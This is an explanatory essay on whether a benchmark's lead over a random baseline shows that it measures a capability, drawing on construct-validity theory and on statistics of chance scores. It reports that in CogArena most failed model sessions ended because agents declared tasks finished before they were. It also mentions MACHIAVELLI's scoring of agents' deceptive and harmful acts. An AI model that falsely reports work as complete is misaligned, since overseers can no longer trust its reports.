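# Random baselines as evidence that an AI benchmark measures capability

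## What are a random baseline and construct validity?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Papers that introduce a benchmark often report a random baseline beside the models' results. This is the score that a program earns by guessing answers or choosing actions at random. Strong models tend to beat it by a wide margin, and some researchers take the margin as a sign that the benchmark measures a real capability, such as mathematical reasoning or planning. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when a test score supports such an interpretation. They call this problem construct validity, and people who study AI benchmarks have adopted the term and much of the argument.

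### How a benchmark produces a score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to write short answers to grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if the model's answer is identical to the one in the key. A program sends the problems to the model, extracts the answer from each response, checks it against the key and reports the share of correct answers.

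All this yields a count of matching answers. The word "reasoning" comes in only when somebody says what the count means.

Benchmarks vary in format. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, while 18.5% consisted only of multiple-choice questions. Other benchmarks place the model in an environment, such as a web browser or a game, where it must act over many steps. Software called a scaffold then passes the tasks to the model and turns its output into clicks and keypresses, and the score depends on what happens in the environment.

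### Random baselines

On a benchmark of 200 questions with four options each, one of them correct, a program that picks each option with equal probability gets 50 right on average and scores 25%. That average is the chance level, and a single run will usually score a little above or below it. If each question had two options, the chance level would be 50%, so a score that is twice the chance level on the four-option benchmark would be no better than guessing.

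Interactive tasks have no list of options to count, so researchers usually run a random agent, a program with no model that picks allowed actions at random. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), which tests how well agents learn how small grid environments work, uses one that chooses with equal probability among six types of action: click, up, down, left, right and do nothing. If it draws "click", it also picks a random position on the grid, and it keeps no memory of what it has seen. Over about 50 runs per environment, with a limit of 1,000 steps, the random agent's mean probability of reaching the goal in the 43 planning tasks was 0.399. An agent that succeeded 40% of the time under the same limit would therefore have done about as well as the random agent.

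The baseline depends on the scoring rule as much as on the tasks. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents complete ten behavioural science experiments in a web browser. They scored each session from 0 to 1 on three things: whether the agent finished the experiment, how accurately it performed compared with human participants, and whether its data showed the patterns that people reliably produce. Their random agent pressed a random valid key on every trial. The same code that scored the models scored its hundred sessions, ten for each experiment. It averaged 0.159 for accuracy and 0.184 for the human patterns, but 1.000 for completion, because a script that keeps pressing keys always gets to the end. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that finishing an experiment is not in itself evidence of ability.

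Designers do not always try to reduce the random score to zero. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of turn-based environments intended to test reasoning, allows for occasional success by random agents.

### Constructs and their validity

An examiner cannot observe mathematical reasoning directly and has to infer it from answers. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call an attribute inferred in this way a "construct", which they define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Their examples include cheerfulness and the ability to plan experiments. Such attributes have no outside measure that everybody would accept as the true value, so one cannot validate a test simply by comparing its scores with that value.

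They use an invented test, X, to show what has to be done instead. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. X needs no further defence as a way to predict sweating. But if somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there is a rival explanation, which is that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat more at that news. Other correlations help to decide between the two. X also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, and it has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims. The high correlations fit a theory of anxiety, and the negligible ones make ambition hard to believe as the explanation.

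Cronbach and Meehl called this web of expected relations a nomological network and held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in one. "Anxiety", for example, means whatever has those relations to sweating, tension and the rest. If two researchers have different networks in mind, one may rightly be unconvinced by evidence that convinces the other.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of a named construct. It is a property of the interpretation, so the same test can support one inference and not another. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Forty years later, Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, based a unified account on the same point, defining validity as an overall judgment about what scores mean and how they may be used.

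Messick also described two ways in which an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, which he called construct underrepresentation. Or its scores may vary with something unrelated to the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. These irrelevant influences can lower or raise scores. Difficult prose in a test of subject knowledge lowers the scores of poor readers who know the subject, while clues in a question's format, or a passage that some candidates have read before, can raise scores above what the candidates' ability warrants. He also listed a propensity to guess among the irrelevant influences. Bean and colleagues raise a modern version of the concern about familiar passages, warning that benchmarks that reuse old exams may contain questions from the models' training data.

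The 1955 definition refers to people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) extends it to AI by treating a language model's capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that no one can measure the way they would measure a person's height. Messick had already allowed for this extension by applying the principles of validity to scores for groups, institutions and objects as well as people.

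### Claims about a score and claims about an ability

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish constructs from what they call criteria. A criterion is directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook, whereas mathematical reasoning is a construct.

Suppose that a system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems with high accuracy. Someone might conclude that it can also answer questions from an algebra textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. We can check the first claim directly by giving the system the textbook questions and counting its correct answers, but we can't check the second so directly. Salaudeen and colleagues regard the second claim as a far bigger leap, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems reveal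 little about either.

They find the same spread of claims around GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. From its accuracy figure one might claim that a system

- answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences accurately;
- answers graduate-level questions in specialised sciences accurately, whatever their format;
- has general reasoning abilities that carry over beyond current human specialisms.

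The benchmark directly measures what the multiple-choice claim is about. We still need to ask whether the questions cover the three sciences well and whether the result would hold in other settings. The claim about general reasoning also needs evidence of construct validity, which no accuracy figure can provide, however high it is.

The narrow claims can still be useful. Salaudeen and colleagues draw on Lissitz and Samuelsen, who objected to treating every kind of validity as part of construct validity. If olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, the olympiad test is good for that purpose even if nobody can agree on what construct it measures. But fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Most of the others need an argument that connects the score to what the reader cares about.

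### The main kinds of evidence

Psychologists have built up a stock of such arguments, and five kinds of evidence come up again and again in writing on AI benchmarks:

- Content evidence shows that the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability.
- Convergent evidence shows that scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, as results on two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should.
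- Discriminant evidence shows that scores do not simply follow those on tests of something else, such as memorisation or verbal fluency.
- Predictive evidence shows that scores forecast how a person or system will later perform outside the test.
- Group differences, which researchers look for in a known-groups comparison, count as evidence when groups that ought to differ in the construct also differ in score.

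Each kind depends on a theory of what the construct's important parts are and which other tests should agree. Psychologists have at least partial theories of anxiety and intelligence. Salaudeen and colleagues note that AI constructs still lack an explicit nomological network, so an author who says a benchmark measures "reasoning" or "planning" often has little theory from which to derive predictions.

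In practice, many authors offer less evidence than this list suggests. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed presented some evidence for the construct validity of the benchmark. They counted generously, accepting even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others that target a similar phenomenon.

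### The inference from the gap

Comparing scores with random guessing is easy, so it is tempting to use that comparison in place of the evidence just listed. The argument for doing so is as follows.

1. A random agent has none of the capability that the benchmark's authors name, and it scores at chance level.
2. Strong models score far above chance level.
3. Therefore the benchmark measures the capability that its authors name.

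Both premises are about scores on a particular set of tasks (a criterion), and anyone with the code can check them by running the agent and the models. The conclusion is about a construct. To reach it, the argument needs support for a premise it leaves out, that the extra points come from the named capability and from nothing else that the models have and the random agent lacks. Cronbach and Meehl warned against a similar shortcut when they wrote that rejecting the null hypothesis (the assumption that there is no effect) "does not finish the job of construct validation". They wanted to know how much of the variation in scores the construct accounts for.

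The CogArena results show why the missing premise matters. In the sessions with enough data to judge, the four inexpensive models that Fernandez and colleagues tested averaged 0.490 for human behavioural patterns, against the random agent's 0.184. This large gap is not enough to show cognitive ability, because the patterns include both capacities and biases. Fernandez and colleagues define capacities as patterns that good performance on the task requires, and biases as departures from the best strategy or preferences that no standard prescribes. The models reproduced the capacities in 31% of testable cases and the biases in 66%. For instance, they showed a preference for saving more lives in moral dilemmas in every testable session, but did not recognise previously seen images above chance in any. Much of the score therefore came from preferences that are little evidence of what the models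 can do, and Fernandez and colleagues advise basing claims about ability only on the capacities.

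## How is chance performance computed, and when is a score above it?

The argument from the gap rests on the difference between a model's score and a guesser's. Interpreting that difference requires knowing which guessing strategy produced the baseline and whether the model could have reached its score by luck.

### Several baselines go by the name "random"

The usual baseline on multiple-choice benchmarks is the uniform guesser, which is right 1/m of the time when there are m options. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, show that this holds even when some options are correct more often than others. The guesser picks every option with probability 1/m, so it has a 1/m chance of picking the correct one. If some questions have more options than others, the chance level is the average of 1/m over the questions.

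When some answers are correct more often than others, guessers that favor those answers score higher than a uniform guesser. If the answer to 70% of a set of yes/no questions is "yes", a program that picks either answer with equal probability scores 50% on average. One that answers "yes" 70% of the time at random scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, and one that always answers "yes" scores 70%. The last is called the most-frequent-answer baseline, though it isn't random. It matters most where one answer is much more common than the others, as in some visual benchmarks. A model that scores 75% on these questions is 25 points above the uniform guesser but only 5 points above the most-frequent-answer baseline.

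In interactive tasks, chance performance depends on which actions the random agent is allowed to choose from. For example, a text game might have ten commands, of which only two work in any given room. The player wins by giving the right command three times in a row, and any other command ends the game. An agent that picks randomly among the working commands wins one game in eight, while an agent that picks among all ten wins one in a thousand. Part of a model's lead over the agent with all ten commands would come from avoiding commands that don't work.

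Even "uniform over all actions" can mean two things. The random agent in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* first chooses among six action types, then chooses a cell if the action is a click. On a 16-by-16 grid, the most common size, it therefore clicks any particular cell with probability 1/1,536 per step. If it instead chose from a single list of the 256 possible clicks and the five other actions, the probability would be 1/261. Over 1,000 steps, the agent has a 48% chance of clicking a given cell at least once, compared with 98% if it used the single list. In an environment where success depends entirely on clicking one cell, using the single list could roughly double the baseline.

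### Estimating a random agent's score

The random agent's mean success rate on the planning tasks was 0.399, but the rate varied widely between environments. In about 50 runs per environment, the agent reached the goal every time in nine environments and never in 13. A model's success in one of those nine is no evidence of planning, but the mean doesn't distinguish them from the 13 where the random agent always failed.

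Fifty runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate in any one environment. The standard error can be as large as 7 percentage points, and an agent that fails all 50 runs may still have a true success rate of up to about 6%. The average over all 43 environments is much more precise, with a standard error of about one point at most. This average depends on the limit of 1,000 steps, since a random agent given more steps would succeed at least as often.

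A random agent's figure can also measure something other than the benchmark's score. In the same benchmark's change-detection tasks, a rule of the environment changes partway through, and the agent has to identify the earliest moment at which the change shows. A random agent has a 0.80 probability of triggering the change within 1,000 steps, but the benchmark doesn't score triggering it. Comparing that figure with Claude Opus 4.6's 19.8% score on change detection would wrongly suggest that the model did far worse than random.

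### How far guessers stray from the average

If a guesser answers n questions and has probability p of getting each one right, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. The average score is p, and the standard deviation of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 200 questions with four options, the standard deviation of a random guesser's score is about 3 percentage points, so roughly 19 guessers in 20 will score between 19% and 31%. With 20 questions, the standard deviation is nearly 10 points, and a score of 35% would not be unusual for a guesser.

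The same distribution gives the share of guessers who would do at least as well as the model. About 6% of guessers get 60 or more of the 200 questions right (30%), and about 1% get 65 or more (32.5%). Researchers commonly call a score significantly above chance if fewer than 5% of guessers would reach it. On this test, 32.5% would meet that standard and 30% would narrowly miss it, though both are above the chance level of 25%.

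The binomial formula assumes that every task has the same p. When the chance of success differs from task to task, the number of successes follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which has a somewhat smaller spread because tasks that are nearly certain or nearly impossible leave little to luck. On the planning tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 made one attempt at each and scored 55.8%, or 24 out of 43, while the random agent would average about 17. Luck hardly affects the nine tasks that the random agent always solves or the 13 that it never solves. Even if each of the other 21 were a coin toss, the standard deviation would be only 2.3 tasks. The model's lead of seven tasks is about three times that, so guessing is a poor explanation of its score if it had about as many steps as the random agent.

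### Ten proteins and one lucky hit

On small benchmarks, a score can be well above the baseline without showing that a system is better than guessing. In *AgenticPosesRanker*, Khiari, Mahmoud and Lill (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5 on a drug design problem. Docking software predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein and proposes several arrangements, called poses. The agent had to pick the pose closest to the one found by crystallography. It did this for ten protein-molecule pairs, each with between 5 and 20 poses. The chance of guessing correctly for each pair is one divided by its number of poses, and the average across the ten pairs is 7.7%.

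With ten pairs, scores go up in steps of 10%, so a single hit puts a score above the 7.7% baseline. A program picking at random would get at least one hit about 55% of the time if every pair had the average chance, and 56% of the time with the actual numbers of poses. Random picking would therefore beat the baseline more often than not, yet Khiari and colleagues write that any accuracy above it "reflects genuine discriminative ability rather than chance".

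| Pairs right | Score | Random pickers that do at least this well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% |
| 3 | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | 50% | under 0.1% |

The agent itself got five right, which is good evidence against luck. Khiari and colleagues ran an exact binomial test, which sums the probabilities of getting five or more right by chance, and reported a p-value below 0.001. Three right answers would have been enough to meet the usual 5% threshold.

 

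The 95% confidence interval for the agent's accuracy is 23.7% to 76.3%. The whole interval is above chance, but it is too wide to show whether the agent is mediocre or good. The interval also assumes ten unrelated cases, but HIV-1 protease and carbonic anhydrase 2 each appear twice. These repeats don't affect the test against guessing, because random picks are independent even when proteins repeat.

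Luck could more easily explain the agent's result on half of the data. Khiari and colleagues chose five pairs on which Smina, an existing docking program, ranks the best pose first, and five on which it does not. On the five that Smina gets wrong, the agent found one correct pose, a score of 20% against a chance level of 5.1%. A random picker would find at least one of the five about 23% of the time. Khiari and colleagues take the fourfold ratio as a sign that the agent's ranking is not random, but elsewhere they acknowledge that five cases are too few for formal testing. That caution is a better guide than the ratio, because one hit is enough to produce an impressive ratio when the baseline is close to zero.

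### The best of many guesses

Khiari and colleagues also refined the agent's prompt on exploratory cases, and they cannot rule out that some of these were among the ten pairs. Trying several versions and keeping the best raises the score expected by chance. On these ten pairs, the best score among ten random pickers would average about 22%, nearly three times the stated chance level.

Yauney and Mimno turned this observation into a baseline. They studied in-context learning, in which a model sees a few worked examples in its prompt before it answers. The choice of examples can change scores a great deal, so researchers often try many prompts on the same questions and report the highest score. Yauney and Mimno argue that the highest score from t prompts should be compared with the highest score from t random guessers.

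The calculation starts from F(k), the probability that a single guesser gets at most k of the n questions right. The best of t guessers gets at most k right only if all of them do. Since they guess independently, the probability of that is F(k) multiplied by itself t times, or F(k)^t. Subtracting the probability that the best gets at most k − 1 leaves the probability that the best gets exactly k:

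F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t.

Multiplying this by k, summing over k from 0 to n, and dividing by n gives the expected score of the best guesser. When t = 1, this score is the ordinary chance level, p.

For 100 questions with two options each, the best of ten random guessers scores 57.5% on average. Only about 7% of single guessers score at least 58%, but the best of ten does so half the time, so a model that scores 58% with the best of ten prompts may just be guessing. This problem shrinks quickly with more questions. On 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best to average 57.5%.

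To see how often this matters, Yauney and Mimno tested six models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llama-2-7b and OLMo-7B, after compressing their weights to 4 bits. They used 16 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, with at most 200 questions per task, and tried up to 200 sets of worked examples. Of the 288 best scores, 255 were above the ordinary chance level, but 56 of those (22%) fell below the stronger baseline. Five tasks accounted for 51 of these 56 scores, and eight tasks had none.

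The 22% doesn't estimate the rate for current systems, because these models were small even in 2024 and were compressed to make the tasks hard for them. Yauney and Mimno found much lower rates when they reanalysed other researchers' results. In one set of experiments, with 11 models and ten prompts per task, 3.3% of the scores above ordinary chance failed the stronger test. In another, with the larger Llama-2-70b and 320 prompt formats, 9.8% failed. The correction matters most when a benchmark is small and new models still score close to chance on it, as often happens when a hard benchmark first appears.

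They also checked whether the stronger baseline predicts performance on questions not used to choose the prompt. They picked the best prompt on three quarters of each task's questions and scored it on the rest, where it beat chance 73% of the time. Comparing the first score with ordinary chance predicted the outcome correctly in 82% of cases, against 79% for the stronger baseline. The ordinary baseline did slightly better because it predicted success nearly every time, but this meant it also predicted success for many prompts that then failed to beat chance. A score above the stronger baseline was a more reliable sign that the prompt would beat chance on new questions.

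The formula for this baseline assumes independent guessers, but prompts given to the same model tend to produce similar answers, so ten prompts may provide fewer than ten independent chances to get lucky. Readers also need to know t. Yauney and Mimno randomly sampled 20 papers on in-context learning from a 2023 conference. Three stated that they reported the best score over several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of times the questions had been used. Reuse by other teams also counts toward t, and a popular benchmark has had many prompts and models tried on it before any one paper appears.

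### Noise in the model's score

The tests so far treat the model's score as fixed and calculate how well a guesser could do by luck. But the model's score also varies from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and ran each configuration ten times. The gap between a configuration's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose its most probable next word, did not remove the variation.

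A program typing at random would fix essentially no software problems, so a few points' difference in a model's score doesn't affect the comparison with random there. It can determine whether a model beats chance when the score is three points above a chance level of 25%. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect a difference of the expected size.

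Some papers count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Under this rule, the model DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% with one attempt and 52.9% with five. The rule also raises the chance baseline. On four-option questions, a guesser allowed five independent attempts would score 76%, so a baseline of 25% would be far too low.

### Scores measured from the baseline

Because chance levels differ, many researchers rescale scores before comparing them. The chance-corrected score is

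(score − chance) / (maximum − chance),

which is 0 for the average guesser and 1 for a perfect score. A score of 62.5% becomes 50% on four-option questions and 25% on two-option questions.

The correction can reverse a ranking. In the world-model benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.8% on planning and 44.2% on predicting hidden parts of a grid. The random agent gets 39.9% on planning, and guessing among the six options of the prediction tasks gets 16.7%. The model's corrected scores are therefore 26% on planning and 33% on prediction.

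The formula follows if a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is s + (1 − s) × chance, and solving for s gives the chance-corrected score. Real models may not behave this way. A model that can always rule out two of four options, and then guesses, scores 50%. Its corrected score is 33%, although it knows no answer outright. The corrected score also depends on the choice of baseline. On the yes/no questions with 70% "yes", a score of 75% becomes 50% if the baseline is uniform guessing and 17% if it is always answering "yes".

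Many video games have no maximum score, so a human player's score can be used instead. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) compares an agent's results across Atari games by dividing its lead over random play by a human tester's lead over random play, so that random play scores 0% and the human scores 100%. This puts games with different points systems on one scale, but when the human barely beats random play, a small change in the agent's score changes its percentage a lot. If random play earns 100 points and an agent earns 300, the agent scores 400% in a game where the human earns 150, and 2% in a game where the human earns 10,100.

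The random agent can serve as a baseline for harm as well as for skill. MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023) is a benchmark of text adventure games with labels for harmful acts such as deception. It scores an agent's harm as a percentage of the random agent's. The random agent's harm depends on how many harmful options the games' writers supplied, so an agent can score below 100 and still do a lot of harm in a game full of them.

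Open-ended environments vary even more in what counts as random behaviour and how bad its results are. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure harm between two reference points. The first is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The second, which they call orthogonal value, is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as one in which every state of the world is drawn at random. An agent's performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the first value towards the second.

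Marklund and colleagues work this out for a small grid with one desirable and one undesirable location. Leaving the grid to its human user is worth about 7.8, and an unrelated course of events is worth 0, since it comes near the good location as often as the bad one. They accept that this drop is not obviously a catastrophe. Their other example is a world in the building game Minecraft where a human player has spent a long time constructing a city. A world drawn at random from all possible arrangements of blocks would almost certainly contain no city. A random agent would do less damage, because it starts in the finished city and can only break things block by block.

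## Why do benchmark authors report the gap, and what does it establish?

A random baseline is usually the easiest comparison for benchmark authors to make. It takes one division for four-option questions, or a short script for an interactive task, which needs no model or human participants.

CogArena shows that a random baseline can be easier to obtain than a human one. Fernandez and colleagues ran their random agent through the experiments a hundred times, but no human participants have completed their versions of the tasks. They computed 24 of their 31 human accuracy figures from data that other researchers had released, derived three from statistics in a published paper and set the other four themselves. Figures from other studies may not fit the new tasks. For example, the images in CogArena's recognition test are probably easier to tell apart than the photographs in the original study,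 so a model may compare better with people than it should. The random agent avoids this problem because it went through the same experiments as the models.

Chance is also better defined than "human performance", which depends on who took part and how hard they tried. Authors can calculate a random guesser's expected score once they specify how it guesses. This baseline gives them the precise null hypothesis that the system's answers are unrelated to the questions.

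### What reporting guidance asks for

At least one prominent set of guidelines, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), includes reporting a random baseline among its 46 criteria for a good benchmark. The criteria come from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and the paper scores 24 benchmarks against them. On the random baseline criterion, a benchmark gets 15 points if its authors state random performance for every task, 10 if they state it for some tasks, 5 if they mention it without giving a figure, and none if they neither mention it nor explain why it doesn't apply.

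Reuel and colleagues argue that the baseline helps readers see how much of a score comes from a model's "inherent capabilities" rather than from chance or the choice of metric. It does this for chance, and often for the metric, because a random agent also earns any points that the scoring awards regardless of ability. But a model that has memorised the answers will also beat the random agent, so the rest of the score need not come from inherent capabilities.

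The criterion is easy to satisfy. On the yes/no questions with 70% "yes", authors could earn all 15 points by reporting the 50% expected from uniform guessing and leaving out the 70% from always answering "yes". They would earn the same 15 points for defining the capability the benchmark tests, because all the criteria have equal weight. Reuel and colleagues don't present a high total as proof of validity, and they left construct validity out of their assessment because they thought judging it would take in-depth analysis by experts in each field.

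The checklist that Bean and colleagues published a year later does not include a random baseline. They do recommend baselines that measure the incidental skills a task requires, such as writing answers in a particular format.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many benchmark papers report a random baseline. Bean and colleagues recorded whether each paper had a human baseline but not whether it had a random one. The BetterBench website gives a score for every criterion, so somebody could compile a count for the benchmarks listed there, though the original 24 were mostly well known. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018), a review of papers from a leading machine learning conference, comes closest to such a count. It found that the "vast majority" did not report or cite an uninformed baseline, a method that ignores the input. Those papers proposed new methods rather than new benchmarks,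 and they are too old to be good evidence of current practice.

There are better figures for the other information that a reader needs to interpret a gap. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed:

- 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when their authors compared results;
- 32.4% had a human baseline;
- 31.2% had a comparison with a more realistic setting.

These percentages are approximate, since the reviewers often had to use judgment. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the low percentage for statistics fits with what Reuel and colleagues found in their smaller sample, where 14 of the 24 benchmarks had neither repeated evaluations nor reported uncertainty. For many benchmarks, then, a reader who knows the chance level still can't tell whether a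 small lead over it is real. About two thirds of the benchmarks in the larger review also have no human score to show how far above chance a person would get.

### Finding faults in the tasks and the scoring

Fernandez and colleagues used a random agent to establish a chance score and to check that the experiments and the scoring ran from start to finish.

That check mattered because the models often failed to finish. CogArena's completion score is the share of five checks that a session passes, including whether the agent completed at least 80% of the expected trials and whether it reached the end. Only 167 of the 400 model sessions passed all five, while the random agent passed all five in each of its 100 sessions, so broken experiments probably don't explain the models' failures. The session records support this. Of the 233 model sessions that failed a check, 191 stopped because the agent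 declared the task finished before it was.

A random agent can complete an experiment without exposing its faults. In one experiment, participants judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. The models saw one screenshot at a time, and a single screenshot contains no motion. The random agent reads only the text of the page, so its run did not reveal this problem. The run also did not reveal that the scoring code was written for 120 trials while the page presented 100, because 100 is 83% of 120, enough to pass the 80% check.

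The random agent was more useful for finding rules that gave credit too easily. After the agent's first run, Fernandez and colleagues changed four of their tests for human behavioural patterns because it passed them too often. One concerned the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. The original test gave credit for cooperating at all, which a random agent is almost certain to do at least once. The new test requires the agent to cooperate more than half the time after its opponent has cooperated.

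The other three tests came from Tiny Alchemy, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Fernandez and colleagues tightened two of them, so that an agent now has to make more discoveries and try a greater share of new combinations than random play does. They dropped the third, which tested for a preference for certain elements but detected one in random play too. They also stopped counting response speed towards accuracy. The random agent had scored well on speed because it responds instantly.

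These changes are a good argument for running a random agent before publishing a benchmark. Each fault had a specific cause that the designers could fix. But the method finds only faults that random key presses trigger, so it would miss a rule that gives undeserved credit only to a more systematic agent.

### Where the random agent's 31 points come from

A random baseline also shows where the useful part of a scale begins. CogArena's composite score, out of 100, weights completion at 15%, accuracy at 35% and human behavioural patterns at 50%. The random agent scores 31.3, so a model that scores 31 has done no better than random key presses, although it has almost a third of the available points.

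More than half of those 31.3 points come from finishing. The random agent always finishes, so it gets the full 15 points for completion on eight of the ten tasks. The other two, on moral dilemmas and risky choices, have no accuracy score, and their accuracy weight is shared between the remaining scores in proportion. Completion is then worth 15/65 of the total, or 23.1 points. The average over the ten tasks is

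(8 × 15 + 2 × 23.1) / 10 = 16.6 points.

The same calculation gives about 4.5 points for accuracy and 10.2 for human patterns, which accounts for the whole 31.3.

The 10.2 points for patterns also need explanation. Each pattern has its own statistical test, and an effect in the expected direction earns full marks if it is significant and half marks if it is not. Most of the random agent's pattern score of 0.184 comes from half marks, which it often gets because many of its small accidental effects fall in the expected direction by chance. It passed only 15 of the 384 tests for which its sessions had enough data, and those passes account for less than 0.04 of the score. Fernandez and colleagues instead attribute the score to tests that reach significance by luck.

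Half marks don't explain the models' lead over the random agent. Fernandez and colleagues regraded the sessions under three other rules, and the random agent's pattern score fell as low as 0.072. The models' scores fell by similar amounts, so their average lead stayed between 0.285 and 0.306.

Completion affects the comparison much more. The table gives each model's composite score, its score counting only human patterns, and its lead over the random agent on both scores.

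| System | Composite | Lead over random | Patterns only | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash-preview | 58.6 | 27.3 | 54.4 | 36.0 |
| kimi-k2.5 | 44.2 | 12.9 | 38.4 | 20.0 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 36.1 | 4.8 | 30.4 | 12.0 |
| qwen3-vl-235b-instruct | 26.4 | −4.9 | 22.8 | 4.4 |
| Random agent | 31.3 | | 18.4 | |

The Qwen model scores below the random agent on the composite but above it on patterns alone. It abandoned many experiments, so it lost points that the random agent gets automatically. In the 41 sessions with enough data to test at least half of the patterns (by weight), it averaged 48.3, similar to most other models. That average somewhat overstates its performance, because the model had no such session on three of the ten tasks.

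The weights also affect how impressive a small lead looks. If completion counted for 20%, accuracy for 40% and patterns for 40%, the random agent would score 36.1 and gpt-5.4-nano 38.4, so the model's lead would shrink from 4.8 points to 2.2. The four models rank in the same order under every weighting Fernandez and colleagues tried, but their distance from random is much less stable, because only the random agent always gets the completion points.

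A single composite can also hide large differences between tasks. All four models beat the random agent by about 30 to 50 points at telling phishing emails from genuine ones, but did worse than it on a foraging task. In that task, players collect rewards from a patch that gradually runs out and decide when to accept the penalty for moving to another. The models chose to stay 96% of the time. The more capable gpt-5.6-sol scored 77.7 in its only session, against 32.6 for the random agent, so the task isn't impossible for a model.

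The random baseline sets only the bottom of the scale. An agent that finished every experiment, matched the average person on every accuracy measure and showed every human pattern would score 86 rather than 100, because matching the average person earns half marks for accuracy. Readers also need the 86 figure to judge how close a model comes to people.

### What does the baseline certify?

Fernandez and colleagues make a stronger claim for their baseline. They write that it "certifies the benchmark's discriminative property", because on every one of the 39 pattern tests, the random agent passed in fewer than half of its sessions.

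The results are better than that criterion requires. The random agent passed 15 times out of 384 (3.9%), and never passed the same test more than twice in ten sessions. A few passes by luck are expected at a 5% significance threshold. So random key presses rarely pass as human behaviour, and a model that passes the same test in session after session is very unlikely to be pressing keys at random.

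A system can ignore the task and still behave differently from the random agent. Each of the random agent's key presses is independent of the last, while a language model has its earlier actions in its input and may start repeating one of them. Long runs of the same response can produce accidental patterns that look significant in a test that assumes independent trials. Successive trials were noticeably related in nearly a quarter of the models' tests of simple proportions, compared with 1.6% of the random agent's. Fernandez and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on resampled blocks of consecutive trials, which preserves the runs. Only 5.5% of the grades changed, and the models' lead over the random agent grew slightly. Their conclusion that the models were not just guessing depends on this analysis as well as on the random baseline.

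The word "certifies" is harder to justify. The criterion is lenient, since a test that the random agent passed in four sessions out of ten would satisfy it. Fernandez and colleagues had also rewritten the tests that random responding passed too easily. They then ran the random agent again, so the final figures confirm that the rewrites worked. The figures are weaker evidence that the tests are good in general, because the designers had used the same kind of agent to decide which tests to rewrite.

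A more basic problem with the claim is that a random agent would also fail a test that nobody can pass, and such a test doesn't discriminate between systems that have an ability and systems that lack it. On eight of the 39 tests, none of the four models ever passed, although one of the eight had enough data in only a single session. The random agent also failed these tests, except for one pass on each of three, so they don't distinguish any of the four models from random key presses. Some of them may still be good tests. For example, gpt-5.6-sol earned full marks for human patterns on the image recognition task, where the four cheaper models had averaged less than the random agent. That difference between models comes from only one session, but it is more relevant to discrimination than the random agent's failures are.

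A clear lead over random also doesn't show which ability a test measures. One of the image recognition tests gives credit for a low rate of false alarms, meaning that the agent seldom says it has seen an image before when the image is new. The four models passed this test in 13 of the 24 sessions with enough data, and the random agent passed it in one of ten. But the same models never recognised old images above chance. An agent that calls almost every image new will raise few false alarms, even if it remembers no images.

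## Why is the gap weak evidence of what a benchmark measures?

A moral reasoning benchmark could have 200 dilemmas with four possible responses each, where every wrong response contains a spelling mistake because its writers took less care over the wrong responses than the right ones. Random guessing would score 25%. If a language model scored 97%, its 72-point lead would be too large to be luck. But a spellchecker would score 100% without any moral reasoning, because only the right responses are free of spelling mistakes.

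The model's 72-point lead over the guesser could come from thinking about the dilemmas or from picking whichever response had no spelling mistakes. To find out more, the authors could correct the spelling and run the model again. A model that had relied on the mistakes would drop towards 25%, while one that had judged the responses on their merits would score about the same.

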